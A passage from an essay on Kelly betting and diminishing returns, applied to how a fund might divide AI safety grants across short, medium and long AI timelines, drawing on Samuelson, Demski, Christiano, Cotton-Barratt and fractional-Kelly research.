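Ziemba, a long-standing advocate of Kelly betting, replied to Samuelson after the investment firm Fidelity asked what the objections were. He concedes nearly all of them in theory and defends Kelly as a practical method for investors who want long-run growth. He also cites the economist Harry Markowitz, who thought it reasonable to say that one portfolio "does better in the long run" than another if it is almost certain to pull ahead and stay there. Markowitz added that this doesn't settle which portfolio an investor with a finite life and bills to pay should choose. The mathematics is therefore largely settled, and the remaining question is whether anyone has a reason to care about being almost surely ahead, apart from caring about expected utility.

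### Whether Kelly is logarithmic utility in disguise

Writers on the forum LessWrong took up that question in 2021. In *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, SimonM (2021) says that the rule is useful because bets are repeated. In one example, a stock is equally likely to rise 50% or fall 40% each day. Its expected return is 5% a day, but one rise and one fall multiply an investment by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so someone who keeps all their money in the stock will almost surely lose nearly all of it eventually. An investor who keeps only a tenth of their money in the stock, rebalancing daily, gains 0.8% over the same two days.

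SimonM accepts that Kelly betting maximises expected log wealth but doubts that people know their own utility functions. People do know that they want a way of betting they can repeat without risking ruin, and thinking about repetition is more useful to them than thinking about utility.

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, disagreed. In *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, Demski (2021) tried to show that nearly every argument for Kelly either assumes logarithmic utility or fails. Repetition makes no difference to someone who wants to maximise expected money, since the best plan for many independent rounds is to maximise expected money in each. The same is true for other power utility functions, as in Samuelson's counterexample. Demski had expected a long series of bets to push most cautious people towards logarithmic behaviour, but dropped the idea after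 reading a proof by the economist Jan Mossin that repeated betting leaves a whole family of utility functions unchanged.

Another common defence is that Kelly betting gives the best typical result. Demski tests this defence on a fair coin that pays back three times the stake. A player starts with $100 and bets half the bankroll on each of 100 flips, so a win doubles the bankroll and a loss halves it. The most likely result is exactly 50 wins, which leaves the player with the original $100, so by that standard the plan is worthless. But 51 wins would leave the player with $400, and 49 wins would leave $25. Each of these results is almost as likely as 50 wins, and their average is $212.50. Planning for the most typical result therefore ignores most of what the bets are worth. Planning for the median similarly ignores how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are.

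Demski allows one exception, for people who want to be richer than everybody else, because no rival strategy should beat Kelly more than half the time. This holds only over enough rounds. Thorp points out that in a single toss of the 60% coin, anyone who stakes more than the Kelly amount finishes ahead of the Kelly bettor 60% of the time. Being the richest is also a strange aim for a donor, who has no reason to want other donors to have less.

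In *on kelly and altruism*, the blogger philh takes a position between the two. philh thinks Kelly betting is desirable because, over enough rounds, it improves the bad, median and good results alike. But this goal isn't a utility function, and philh thinks people who have one should maximise it and ignore Kelly. On this view, Bankman-Fried's thread confused two different goals.

Demski is more convincing about what follows from repetition, but still calls Kelly a decent rule of thumb. Most people think it's crazy to bet everything on a 51% chance of doubling their money, which suggests their utility is closer to logarithmic than to linear. Separate evidence suggests that wellbeing rises roughly with the logarithm of income. Neither reason applies easily to philanthropy, because both concern what people get from spending money on themselves, and Shulman's case for large bets starts from the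 claim that donations are different.

### Christiano's argument from influence

Christiano's argument needs no long series of bets. It applies to any altruist who tries to maximise their expected share of world wealth.

Suppose that world wealth will either double or halve, with equal probability. An altruist who owns a tiny part of it can hold the same mix of assets as everyone else, or hold cash that keeps its value. The mix has an expected return of 25%, against zero for cash, but it leaves the altruist's share of world wealth unchanged in both cases. With cash, the share halves in the boom and doubles in the slump, when the same money buys more influence. On average, the share rises by 25%.

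If an altruist's wealth d is small compared with everyone else's wealth X, the altruist's share of the total is about d/X, so one more dollar is worth about 1/X. That is also the slope of log(X), so log(X + d) is approximately log(X) + d/X. The altruist can't change log(X), so maximising the expected share is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of the world's wealth. This assumes that the altruist's choices don't affect what others have, which would be false for a founder whose company made millions of other people richer.

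The logarithm here applies to everyone's combined wealth, so Christiano's argument supports caution only about risks that other people share. A small altruist should still stake everything on a favourable private bet unrelated to the world economy, just as when the logarithm applies to the pool of donors' money.

Christiano draws a similar distinction between causes. A donor to a rare cause supplies much of its money, so the cause loses funding when that donor's investments do badly. Such a donor should follow something like the Kelly rule. In Christiano's version, the donor estimates what fraction of the world's wealth is in each kind of asset, holds the same fractions, and rebalances as prices change.

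Some donors can follow the Kelly rule without diversifying their own money. A donor to a common cause can do this because the cause depends on its supporters' combined holdings. This donor should invest in whatever brings the combined portfolio closer to the Kelly mix. Christiano suspected that other altruists invested too cautiously, and concluded that a donor to a common cause should probably put everything into relatively risky assets.

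Trammell agrees that someone who wants the largest expected share of world wealth should invest roughly as if they had logarithmic utility, but doubts that influence is proportional to that share. It would be proportional if control of the future were a zero-sum contest, with no gains from trade. If people can bargain, an altruist will first buy the changes that others resist least. For example, an altruist with 1% of the world's wealth might pay others to drop a dangerous project they barely care about. The next 1% would have to go on changes that others resist more. Doubling the share could then give the altruist much less than twice the influence, so the altruist should be more cautious than Christiano's rule implies.

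Neither offers evidence about how influence varies with wealth, but Trammell's objection still shows that the logarithm doesn't follow from caring about influence alone. Whether it follows also depends on how people will make decisions in the long run, which is very hard to predict.

### What a proportional split across timelines would need

The growth argument would support the fund's proportional split of $30m, $50m and $20m if the fund faced many such races and could restake its returns each time, so it matters whether money bet on a timeline ever comes back. In a single race, the claim that Kelly wins almost surely can be badly wrong. Suppose a rival fund ignores long timelines and gives $40m to short and $60m to medium. It has put more than the proportional fund on both of those scenarios, so it has an 80% chance of coming out ahead and falls behind only if timelines turn out to be long.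 Over many races, the rival would go broke the first time the long scenario won, and the proportional fund would then lead for good, but that doesn't help a fund that runs only one race. *local memes against geometric rationality* similarly argues that people who expect the world to end soon have only a few rounds of betting left, which makes it hard to justify planning for long-run outcomes.

A fund that divides its money only once can still use the proportional rule if the value of its spending is logarithmic, as *Conditional Rényi Divergences and Horse Betting* confirms for a single race. But this argument doesn't use the growth theorem, and the fund needs evidence about how quickly the returns on its grants diminish.

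The influence argument is harder to apply to grants, because Christiano was writing about investments, which altruists keep, whereas they give grants away. A funder would have to believe that spending on a scenario buys influence over how it goes, in proportion to their share of some total. A funder who thinks, like Dickens, that money will stop mattering once AI transforms the world also couldn't rely on a share of the world's wealth for influence afterwards.

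Even if the analogy holds, it supports splitting the fund's own budget in proportion to the probabilities only when other funders contribute very little, as with a rare cause. In the example, the fund supplies $100m of the $850m total, which makes AI risk a common cause. By Christiano's reasoning, the fund should try to bring the total into line with the probabilities, which would mean $255m for short timelines, $425m for medium and $170m for long. Other funders will already have spent $500m on long timelines, nearly three times the target, and left short and medium timelines each more than $200m below target. The fund should therefore give nothing to long timelines, whereas the proportional rule would give them $20m.

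## The case for letting diminishing returns within each scenario set the split

Diminishing returns can also lead a fund to divide its money between scenarios, even if it isn't risk-averse and doesn't rely on the growth theorem or any claim about influence. As the best grants in one scenario run out, the next dollar there does less good, until it would do more in another scenario. The split then depends on how fast returns fall in each scenario and how much everyone else is spending there.

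In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt asked how to balance safety work that assumes AI comes soon against work that assumes it comes decades later. Almost everyone at the time thought a late date much more likely. But a late date would leave many more years, and probably many more people, for the work, so each extra contribution would add less. To weigh these two effects, he needed a formula for how fast the value of extra work falls as more work is done.

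### Problems of unknown difficulty

The formula comes from a series of blog posts in which Cotton-Barratt considers problems that people only have to solve once, such as building an economical fusion reactor. He supposes that each problem takes a fixed number of dollars, D, to solve, and that spending any less achieves nothing. Nobody knows D in advance, so the chance of success after spending z dollars is the chance that D is no more than z.

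He is interested in problems where people don't even know the order of magnitude of D. As a rough test, no tenfold range, such as $10m to $100m, should have more than a 30% chance of containing it. On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width, such beliefs form a wide and fairly flat curve. Cotton-Barratt treats the curve as completely flat between the lowest plausible difficulty x and the highest plausible difficulty y. The chance of success is then

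log(z/x) / log(y/x).

Every doubling of z adds the same amount to this chance. The chance that one more dollar makes the difference is the function's slope, which is proportional to 1/z, so it halves when total spending doubles.

Suppose D, the total spending needed for success, is between $10m and $100bn and is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold steps in that range. Each tenfold increase in spending then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5. A further $50m adds about 7.5 points if people have already spent $50m, but only about 1 point if they have spent $500m.

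The value of an extra dollar depends much less on the width of the range of possible difficulties than on the amount already spent. If the difficulty of one problem could span six orders of magnitude and that of another only three, an extra dollar is worth twice as much on the second, other things being equal. Cotton-Barratt therefore left the width of the range out of his simple models.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

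The 2015 report treats safety for early AI and safety for late AI as two separate problems of unknown difficulty. "Soon" means within 20 years and "later" means 20 to 70 years away. In the first model, work done today has no effect on how much other people do. An extra dollar for one of the problems is then worth

probability × relevance / total resources.

Total resources are everything that anyone will have spent on the problem by the time AI arrives. Relevance accounts for what *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord 2014) calls nearsightedness. People who work on a danger decades ahead may pick the wrong danger or the wrong approach. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

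The second model uses the opposite assumption, that work today attracts more work tomorrow. Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Cotton-Barratt supposes that the total work on each problem grows exponentially, so anyone who adds 1% to all the work done so far keeps the total 1% higher at every later date. Because the chance of success depends on the logarithm of the total, that 1% is worth the same whether AI arrives in 10 years or in 50. It is cheaper to add 1% to a small total than to a large one, so an extra dollar is worth

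probability / work done so far.

Cotton-Barratt then collected guesses from researchers at the institute.

| Ratio | Guesses | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability, soon to later | eight guesses from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of work today, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total resources, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

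Using the median estimates, the direct-work model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. This means an extra dollar aimed at early AI does about 3.3 times as much good as one aimed at late AI, even though late AI is more than four times as likely. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, so in that model an extra dollar does about 1.5 times as much good when aimed at late AI.

Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude, and that the numbers are weak evidence for giving early AI more attention. He also concluded that work on late AI is useful mainly because it attracts more work, so people should design it with that in mind.

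These are guesses a handful of colleagues made in 2015, when "soon" meant before 2035. Both results are proportional to the probability ratio, so they rise quickly for anyone who thinks early AI is more likely than those colleagues did.

| Probability ratio, soon to later | Direct-work model | Growth model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.07 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.17 (lowest guess) | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.22 (median) | 3.3 | 0.7 |
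| 0.33 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 15.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.7 (highest guess) | 25.5 | 5.1 |

Someone who now thinks the two periods are equally likely would get 15 from the first model and 3 from the second, so both would favour early AI. But the other ratios also change when people's timelines shorten. If funders respond by moving money towards early AI, the resource ratio falls, and a fall from 10 to 2 would bring the first model's 15 back down to 3. Forethought's newer leverage estimates don't clearly favour short timelines.

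The colleagues' guesses also varied widely. In the direct-work model, multiplying the lowest guesses together gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Probably nobody held either combination, but Cotton-Barratt observed that swapping one person's guesses for another's could reverse the conclusion. The 3.3 depends too much on whose guesses are used to count as a measurement, so the formula is the more durable part of the report.

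### Topping up what others spend

The two models value one extra dollar, whereas a fund with $100m also has to know when to stop. The logarithm answers that too. Suppose other funders spend o on a scenario and the fund adds x. The chance of success there rises with log(o + x), so the fund should maximise

sum of p × s × log(o + x),

where p is the scenario's probability and s is its stakes. The next dollar in a scenario is worth p × s / (o + x), which at the best division is equal in every scenario that the fund supports. Total spending in those scenarios, the fund's own plus everyone else's, must therefore be proportional to probability times stakes. A scenario that already has more than its share gets nothing, because the fund can't take other people's money out.

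In the running example the stakes are equal, so the value of a dollar depends only on each scenario's probability and total spending. With spending in millions, the first dollar is worth 0.3/50 = 0.006 on short timelines, 0.5/200 = 0.0025 on medium and 0.2/500 = 0.0004 on long. The fund therefore gives to short timelines first. After it gives $70m, total spending there reaches $120m and the next dollar is worth 0.3/120 = 0.0025, the same as on medium. The fund then divides its last $30m between short and medium in the ratio of their probabilities, 3 to 5.

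| | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other funders' spending | $50m | $200m | $500m |
| The fund's grants | $81m | $19m | $0 |
| Total | $131m | $219m | $500m |
| Total per percentage point of probability | $4.4m | $4.4m | $25m |

Leverage on short timelines falls as the fund spends on them. The fund's first dollar goes four times as far on short timelines as on medium ones, because others have spent a quarter as much on short timelines. By the time the fund has given short timelines $81m, the advantage has dropped to 1.67, at which point the two are equally good buys and the fund has no reason to give short timelines more.

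To see how much the exact split matters, suppose again that the difficulty in each scenario lies between $10m and $100bn. The fund's money then raises the overall chance of success as follows.

| How the fund divides $100m | Added chance of success, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| $81m short, $19m medium | 3.63 |
| All on short | 3.58 |
| Proportional rule ($30m, $50m, $20m) | 2.83 |
| All on medium | 2.20 |
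| All on long | 0.40 |

Putting everything on short timelines is almost as good as the best division. The proportional rule loses about a fifth of the possible gain, mostly because it gives too little to the scenario that other funders have neglected. So a fund can get most of the gain by correctly identifying the neglected scenario and funding it, and where it puts the last $19m matters much less.

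The division also changes gradually as the inputs change. Moving one percentage point of probability from medium to short shifts about $4m, whereas under constant leverage a small change can shift the whole $100m. Doubling the stakes in the medium scenario shifts about $50m to it, leaving $31m for short and $69m for medium.

Relevance changes the split only if it differs between the fund's money and other people's. If all money for long timelines is half as useful, the split stays the same. But if only the fund's money is half as useful, because the fund spends now and others will spend later with better information, then the others' $500m does as much as $1bn from the fund, and long timelines look even less attractive.

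Growth is a reason to give more to long timelines. The fund's last dollar on short timelines is worth nearly six times its first dollar on long ones, so a grant for long timelines can compete if each dollar eventually brings in about six dollars' worth of useful work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. That is a high return for a research grant, but well below Ord's ratio of a hundred hours for one. The zero in the table therefore applies to direct work on long timelines, and a programme that draws many new people into the field might achieve the required return.

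Cotton-Barratt found a similar pattern when he asked how much a sole funder should spend on a problem whose solution would bring a benefit B every year. The next dollar is worth kB/z, where k measures the problem's tractability and z is total spending so far. B, k and 1/z correspond to scale, tractability and neglectedness, the three criteria that GiveWell and 80,000 Hours use informally to compare causes. If the interest rate is i, the funder should keep spending until z reaches kB/i, so doubling the benefit doubles the optimal total.

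### One donor and the whole pool

A donor with $1m should give all of it to short timelines. The donation raises total spending there only from $50m to $51m, so its last dollar does about 98% as much good as its first. That is still more than twice as much good as a dollar given to medium timelines would do. An observer who saw only this donor's grants would conclude that the donor was risk-neutral and believed in constant leverage.

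Larger donors go further into diminishing returns, so the best split between short and long timelines depends on the size of the budget, even when the probabilities and the spending by others are the same.

| Budget | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1m | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| $70m | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| $100m | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| $500m | 46% | 54% | 0% |
| $1,750m | 40% | 60% | 0% |
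| $5,000m | 34% | 54% | 13% |

The fund should spend nothing on long timelines until its budget exceeds $1.75bn. As the budget grows, the shares approach the scenario probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. If one funder controlled all the money in the field, o, the spending by others, would be zero in every scenario, and that funder would follow the proportional rule exactly. The field's combined money should therefore be split as a Kelly bettor would split it, even if each contributor's own split looks recklessly concentrated.

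Cotton-Barratt's argument resembles Kelly's only in its formula. The logarithm comes from not knowing how hard a problem is rather than from repeated bets, so the argument applies even to a fund that spends its money only once.

The fund can also give nothing to a scenario with a 20% chance of happening, which a lone Kelly bettor would never do. Other people have already spent $500m on work on that scenario, and the fund cares whether the work has been paid for, not who paid.

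Cotton-Barratt conjectures a general version of the rule for the pool. If people know the value of solving each of several problems but have no idea how hard each one is, the best plan is to work on all of them at once, with resources in proportion to the benefits.

### Is the logarithm an assumption?

Trammell objects that this argument for logarithmic returns assumes its conclusion. Cotton-Barratt gets a logarithm because he assumes that beliefs about difficulty are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Assuming an even spread on another scale would give a different curve.

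The fund's split depends heavily on the choice of scale. If beliefs are flat on an ordinary dollar scale, every dollar adds the same chance of success, and the fund should give all $100m to medium timelines. If they are flat on a square-root scale, the chance of success rises with the square root of spending, and the fund should give $43m to short timelines and $57m to medium.

Cotton-Barratt concedes much of this. He calls the flat curve "never exactly true", and the 2015 appendix warns that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change the results. *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* makes a related point about scale, tractability and neglectedness, the three criteria for comparing causes. Multiplied together, they give the value of the next dollar whatever the returns look like, but they imply logarithmic returns only if scale and tractability stay the same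 as spending grows.

Still, some scales describe ignorance better than others. Suppose somebody knows only that a problem will cost between $10m and $100bn. If they spread their beliefs evenly over the ordinary scale, they are 90% sure that it will cost more than $10bn. On the square-root scale they are 69% sure, and on the logarithmic scale 25%. The first two are fairly confident opinions that the problem is hard. A funder may have good grounds for such an opinion, but shouldn't get it by accident from the choice of scale. Trammell is right that the logarithm comes from an assumption, but the assumption is reasonable for somebody who has no idea of the order of magnitude.

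Cotton-Barratt's second argument doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about a single problem. He imagines a field with many problems whose difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude and are unrelated to their benefits. People solve the easiest ones first. About as many problems cost $2m to $4m as cost $1m to $2m, and the two groups have roughly the same total benefit, but the more expensive group takes twice as much money to solve. Each doubling of total spending therefore does roughly the same amount of good.

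Returns are also roughly logarithmic if people choose the problems with the best ratio of benefit to cost. The pattern weakens somewhat if they know nothing about the problems and work on all of them in parallel. Cotton-Barratt tested this second case with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. When total spending rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of the next unit fell by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

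The second argument still assumes an even spread on a logarithmic scale, so it doesn't fully answer Trammell. But the assumption is now about the problems in a field, so researchers could check it against what past problems cost to solve. Estimates of how fast returns to philanthropy fall vary a good deal.

Trammell adds that even if research output grows logarithmically, the good it does may not be proportional to the output. This objection applies to the second argument, since the hundredth solved problem in a field might matter much less than the first. It is weaker against the 2015 models, in which the output is a chance of averting a catastrophe, because a funder who is risk-neutral about good done values each percentage point of that chance equally.

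A more practical worry is that the logarithm breaks down at the ends of the range. Cotton-Barratt's example is a task that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a large, predictable amount of routine work. Spending less than the routine work costs can't succeed. If making early AI safe required $150m of routine work before anything else could help, the fund's $100m on top of others' $50m would only just pay for that work, leaving no chance of success. The fund should then give everything to medium timelines, where total spending is already past that point. Funders who think short timelines are hopeless without far more money than anyone will spend are in effect making this argument, and the topping-up rule doesn't answer it.

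### Predicting what others will spend

A fund using the rule has to forecast what others will spend in each scenario, including funders who use the same rule. Suppose ten funds with $100m each rely on the figures in the example and each give $81m to short timelines. Total spending there reaches $862m. If they had planned together, they would have stopped when the total reached $469m and put the rest of their money into medium timelines.

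Other funders may also react to the fund's grants. Cotton-Barratt assumes that they don't, but says that this assumption could be wrong in either direction. A grant can draw others in by showing that an area is worthwhile, or lead them to give less by using up the best opportunities. If others withdrew a dollar from short timelines for every dollar the fund gave, the fund's $81m would in effect pay for whatever they did with the money instead.

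Uncertainty about others' spending makes a scenario more attractive than their average spending suggests. Suppose others are equally likely to spend $100m or $900m on long timelines, rather than certain to spend $500m. The fund's first dollar there is worth 0.002 in the first case and 0.0002 in the second. The average is about 0.0011, the same as if others were certain to spend $180m. That is still less than half of what the fund's last dollar is worth on short timelines, so the split doesn't change, but it could if the two values were closer.

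In 2015 Cotton-Barratt suspected that people were neglecting early AI, partly because few researchers want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look pointless afterwards. Toby Ord told Wiblin in August 2026 that broad timelines call for a balanced portfolio of approaches, but agreed that work on short timelines is more neglected. Ord's two points are compatible under the topping-up rule, because the whole pool should be balanced and an individual funder should give to whatever is neglected. However, the claim of neglect rests on impressions. Delaney suggests that somebody should analyse how much of the safety community's effort goes towards each timeline. Without such figures, a fund has to guess the second row of its table.

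## The case for shrinking timeline bets when the probabilities are poorly known

The fund also has to guess its probabilities, and the two forecasters in the example disagree about them. Gamblers often use fractional Kelly to allow for errors in their estimates, and some funders would likewise bet less on any one timeline. Whether they should depends on how they arrived at their probabilities and where the money goes when they cut a bet.

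### Why noise makes the full Kelly stake too large

Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of heads and pays even money. A gambler estimates that chance at 50% half the time and 70% the other half, so the estimates are right on average. The gambler doesn't bet when the estimate is 50%, but stakes 40% of the bankroll when it is 70%, which is twice the correct Kelly stake and loses about 0.2% a round in the long run. Overall, the gambler gains nothing from a coin that could have earned 2% a round. Halving the Kelly stakes to 0 and 20% raises average growth to about 1% a round.

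On this coin, staking ten points too much reduces growth about as much as staking ten points too little. Cutting every stake by the same proportion still helps because it reduces the largest stakes most, and those are usually the ones that errors have inflated.

Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, give a general model for small edges. If the true chance of winning at even money is 0.5 + d, a bettor who stakes a fraction a of the bankroll gets a growth rate of about

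2ad − a²/2.

This is largest at a = 2d, the Kelly stake, where it equals 2d². Now suppose the bettor estimates the edge as d + e, where e is an error, and stakes the full 2(d + e). The growth rate becomes 2(d² − e²). If the errors average zero and have variance s², average growth is

2(d² − s²).

A bettor whose typical error is as large as the edge therefore makes nothing, and one with larger errors loses money. If the bettor stakes only a fraction k of the full amount, average growth is 4kd² − 2k²(d² + s²), and the best fraction is

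k = d² / (d² + s²).

This is one half when the typical error equals the edge. For the 60% coin, where the edge is 10 percentage points, the model gives these results.

| Typical error in the estimate | Growth at full Kelly | Best fraction of Kelly | Growth at that fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0% | 100% | 2.0% |
| 5 points | 1.5% | 80% | 1.6% |
| 10 points | 0% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 15 points | −2.5% | 31% | 0.6% |

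The table assumes that the gambler backs tails whenever the estimate falls below 50%. Aldous and Bruss also consider a gambler who can only back heads and otherwise stays out. Staying out avoids some of the worst mistakes, so with a typical error of 10 points this gambler earns about 0.5% a round at full Kelly instead of nothing. In preliminary work, they found it difficult to improve on that growth rate by allowing for error. One obstacle is that the best fraction depends on the true edge, which the gambler doesn't know.

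### Tennis, stocks and horse races

*Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* (Baker and McHale, 2013) looks for the fraction of the Kelly stake that gives the highest average growth when estimates scatter around the truth. *Fractional Kelly* (Morse) reproduces the method for an event with a 70% chance at even money. The best stake is about half Kelly if the typical error is 20 percentage points and nearly full Kelly if it is 5. The small-edge formula gives 50% and 94% of Kelly for these two cases, so it works well even for an edge this large.

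Baker and McHale also prove that some shrinkage always helps in their model, however the errors are distributed, as long as the bettor can take either side of the bet. They tested several ways of estimating the right fraction in a simulation and on tennis betting data. *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* reports that the shrunken stakes improved on the ordinary Kelly stakes in both.

The same formula turns up in investing. *Partial Kelly Portfolios and Shrinkage Estimators* (Rising and Wyner, 2012) considers an investor who puts part of their money into an approximate Kelly portfolio and keeps the rest in a safe asset. This investor holds the same portfolio as a full Kelly investor who has moved the estimated return on the stocks part of the way towards the safe return. Statisticians call this shrinkage. They mix a noisy estimate with a steadier one, accepting some bias to reduce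 the average error.

Rising and Wyner compared two simulated investors in 1,000 trials, each with 25 randomly chosen large American stocks. One investor shrank the estimates of average returns but had to estimate how the stocks moved together. The other knew exactly how the stocks moved together but used raw estimates of average returns. The investor with the shrunken estimates did far better. Rising and Wyner conclude that fractional Kelly succeeds because it reduces estimation error, not because it reduces risk.

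Metel extended the work to races with many runners, using 6,000 races at Tokyo Racecourse. One method, called "robust", picked stakes that should reach a minimum expected log wealth with high probability despite uncertainty about the horses' chances. Another averaged each horse's chance over the uncertainty in the statistical model and then bet full Kelly. Every simulated bettor started with 500.

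| Method | Average final bankroll | Races bet on | Average stake per race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full Kelly | 1,039 | 493 | 12.6 |
| Half Kelly | 743 | 493 | 5.4 |
| Full Kelly with averaged chances | 1,044 | 502 | 12.9 |
| Robust, with 99% probability | 1,244 | 250 | 21.1 |

The robust method returned 10, 15 or 41 percentage points more than full Kelly, depending on whether Metel required 90%, 95% or 99% probability. It skipped about half the races the Kelly bettor played and staked more on the rest, so it didn't shrink every bet.

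Half Kelly did badly in Tokyo, keeping only a little over half of full Kelly's growth. With correct probabilities it should keep about three quarters, and more if full Kelly stakes too much, so the full Kelly bettor doesn't seem to have been overbetting. This may be because Metel's model already used the betting odds as an input, which pulled its estimates towards the crowd's. Metel also seems to have fitted the model and simulated the bets on the same races, which would hide errors that would show up in new races. The Tokyo results are therefore weak evidence for or against uniform shrinkage.

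### Demski's objection

In *Never Go Full Kelly*, SimonM recommends staking a fraction d²/(d² + s²) of the Kelly amount, where d is the edge and s is its standard deviation. This rule of thumb is based on Baker and McHale's work. In the comments, Demski objected that doubt about a probability can't by itself be a reason to bet less.

Consider a gambler who thinks the coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 50% or 70%. The expected logarithm of wealth after staking a fraction f is

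½ × [0.5 × log(1 + f) + 0.5 × log(1 − f)] + ½ × [0.7 × log(1 + f) + 0.3 × log(1 − f)],

which simplifies to

0.6 × log(1 + f) + 0.4 × log(1 − f).

A gambler who is sure the chance is 60% uses the same formula, so both gamblers should stake 20%. Only the average probability across the gambler's models affects a single decision. Demski writes that model uncertainty may make heads seem less likely, but the probability "already prices that in". Model uncertainty also affects how much the gambler should learn from the result, but that matters only for later bets.

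The averaging step doesn't depend on the logarithm, because the expected value of any plan is a weighted sum in which each probability appears once. So it applies equally to a risk-neutral fund, to the proportional rule, and to a fund that tops up other people's spending. If a fund has already averaged over everything it considers plausible and arrived at probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, they need no further shrinking.

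SimonM replied that the two were averaging over different things. SimonM held the true probability fixed and averaged over the estimates a bettor might make, while Demski held the estimate fixed and averaged over what the true probability might be. Demski thought SimonM's method took a "God's-eye view", since real bettors never know the true probability and have to choose using their own beliefs. Demski said full Kelly does seem too high in some sense, but thought this argument against it failed.

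An example with many coins shows how both can be right about the stake. Suppose half the coins have a 40% chance of heads and half have a 60% chance, and a gambler's estimates are always 10 points too high or too low. An estimate of 70% therefore means the true chance is 60%. The error and the edge are both 10 points, so by the small-edge formula the gambler should bet half Kelly, which is a 20% stake when the estimate is 70%.

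A gambler who keeps records will notice that coins rated at 70% come up heads only 60% of the time. The gambler will then rate them at 60% and bet full Kelly, which is also 20%. SimonM's gambler corrects for the overconfidence by shrinking the stake, while Demski's does so by shrinking the probability. Doing both would mistakenly correct for the same error twice.

The original estimates in this example are unbiased, meaning that for any given coin they are right on average. They aren't calibrated, because events rated at 70% don't happen 70% of the time. Aldous and Bruss point out that unbiasedness and calibration are different properties but nearly coincide when errors are small. They differ greatly when errors are as large as the edge. Demski's conclusion holds for calibrated probabilities, while the shrinkage formulas apply to raw ones.

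SimonM argued that "being calibrated isn't the same as being right". Somebody who rates every match at 50% may be perfectly calibrated but shouldn't bet against an expert. Demski agreed that such a person shouldn't bet, but thought the reason was the expert's greater knowledge, not doubt about the 50%. Demski seems right, because the expert's willingness to bet is evidence, and a bettor who takes it into account will change the probability itself.

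### Probabilities that still need correcting

A timeline forecaster can't keep records like the coin gambler's, because AI will transform the world only once, so it is hard to know whether a 30% probability of short timelines is calibrated. The fund's figures need correcting in any case, because they come from one forecaster and leave out another who may be just as good.

Election bettors often make this kind of correction. *Never Go Full Kelly* quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on a hypothetical 2024 race in which the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gives one side a 90% chance and the betting market gives it 62%. Mowshowitz would put the chance at about 80%. At the market's odds, the Kelly stake is 74% of the bankroll for a 90% chance and 47% for an 80% chance. Mowshowitz would therefore be betting about two thirds of Kelly by the site's figure, but full Kelly by his own final estimate.

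Selection is another source of error. Chu, Wu and Swartz, in *Modified Kelly Criterion*, observe that sports bettors often overestimate their bets' chances of winning. Even bettors whose errors average zero do this, because they tend to bet when their error favours the bet. In the cases the paper studies, allowing for uncertainty in the estimated probabilities always reduces the stake, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on how losses from overbetting and underbetting are scored.

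Aldous and Bruss describe the same effect in an auction where each person bids their estimate of what an item is worth to them. The highest bidder has probably overestimated and, if they have to pay what they bid, loses money on average.

A funder can make this mistake by acting on whichever forecast is most striking. Suppose the right probability for short timelines is 30%, and ten forecasters make independent errors, typically of 10 points in either direction. The highest of the ten forecasts will average about 45%. A fund that adopts it and follows the proportional rule will give short timelines $45m instead of $30m. Averaging all ten forecasts removes most of the error.

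Both corrections are consistent with Demski's argument, since a careful reasoner would make them before settling on a probability. They still matter in practice, because funders often hear a forecast without knowing how many others were available or why this one reached them.

### What a funder can shrink towards

A gambler who bets less keeps the difference in cash. A funder who has to spend the whole budget before AI transforms the world can't do that, because any dollar taken from one scenario has to go to another. Advice to bet less is therefore incomplete for such a funder, who also needs to know which scenarios should get the money.

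Fractional Kelly offers an answer when there is a market. If the market puts the chance of an event at q and the bettor puts it at p, the Kelly stake is (p − q)/(1 − q). Suppose the bettor replaces p with a mixture, kp + (1 − k)q. The stake becomes

k × (p − q)/(1 − q),

which is k times the original. Half Kelly is thus the same as full Kelly with a probability halfway between the bettor's and the market's. For the 60% coin at even money the halfway figure is 55%, and the stake is 10%.

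*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) derives this result and interprets k as the bettor's confidence relative to the crowd's. If the bettor has seen t independent observations and thinks the market price reflects t′ observations, k is t/(t + t′). Half Kelly suits a bettor who thinks the price reflects as much information as they have, but different information.

A fund betting on a race with several runners can apply the same idea by splitting part of its money according to its own probabilities and the rest according to the market's. But timeline funders have no very good market to consult. People who agree with Dickens that money won't matter after the singularity have little reason to bet on an early date, since they would collect their winnings too late to use them. A market price could therefore understate the chance of short timelines.

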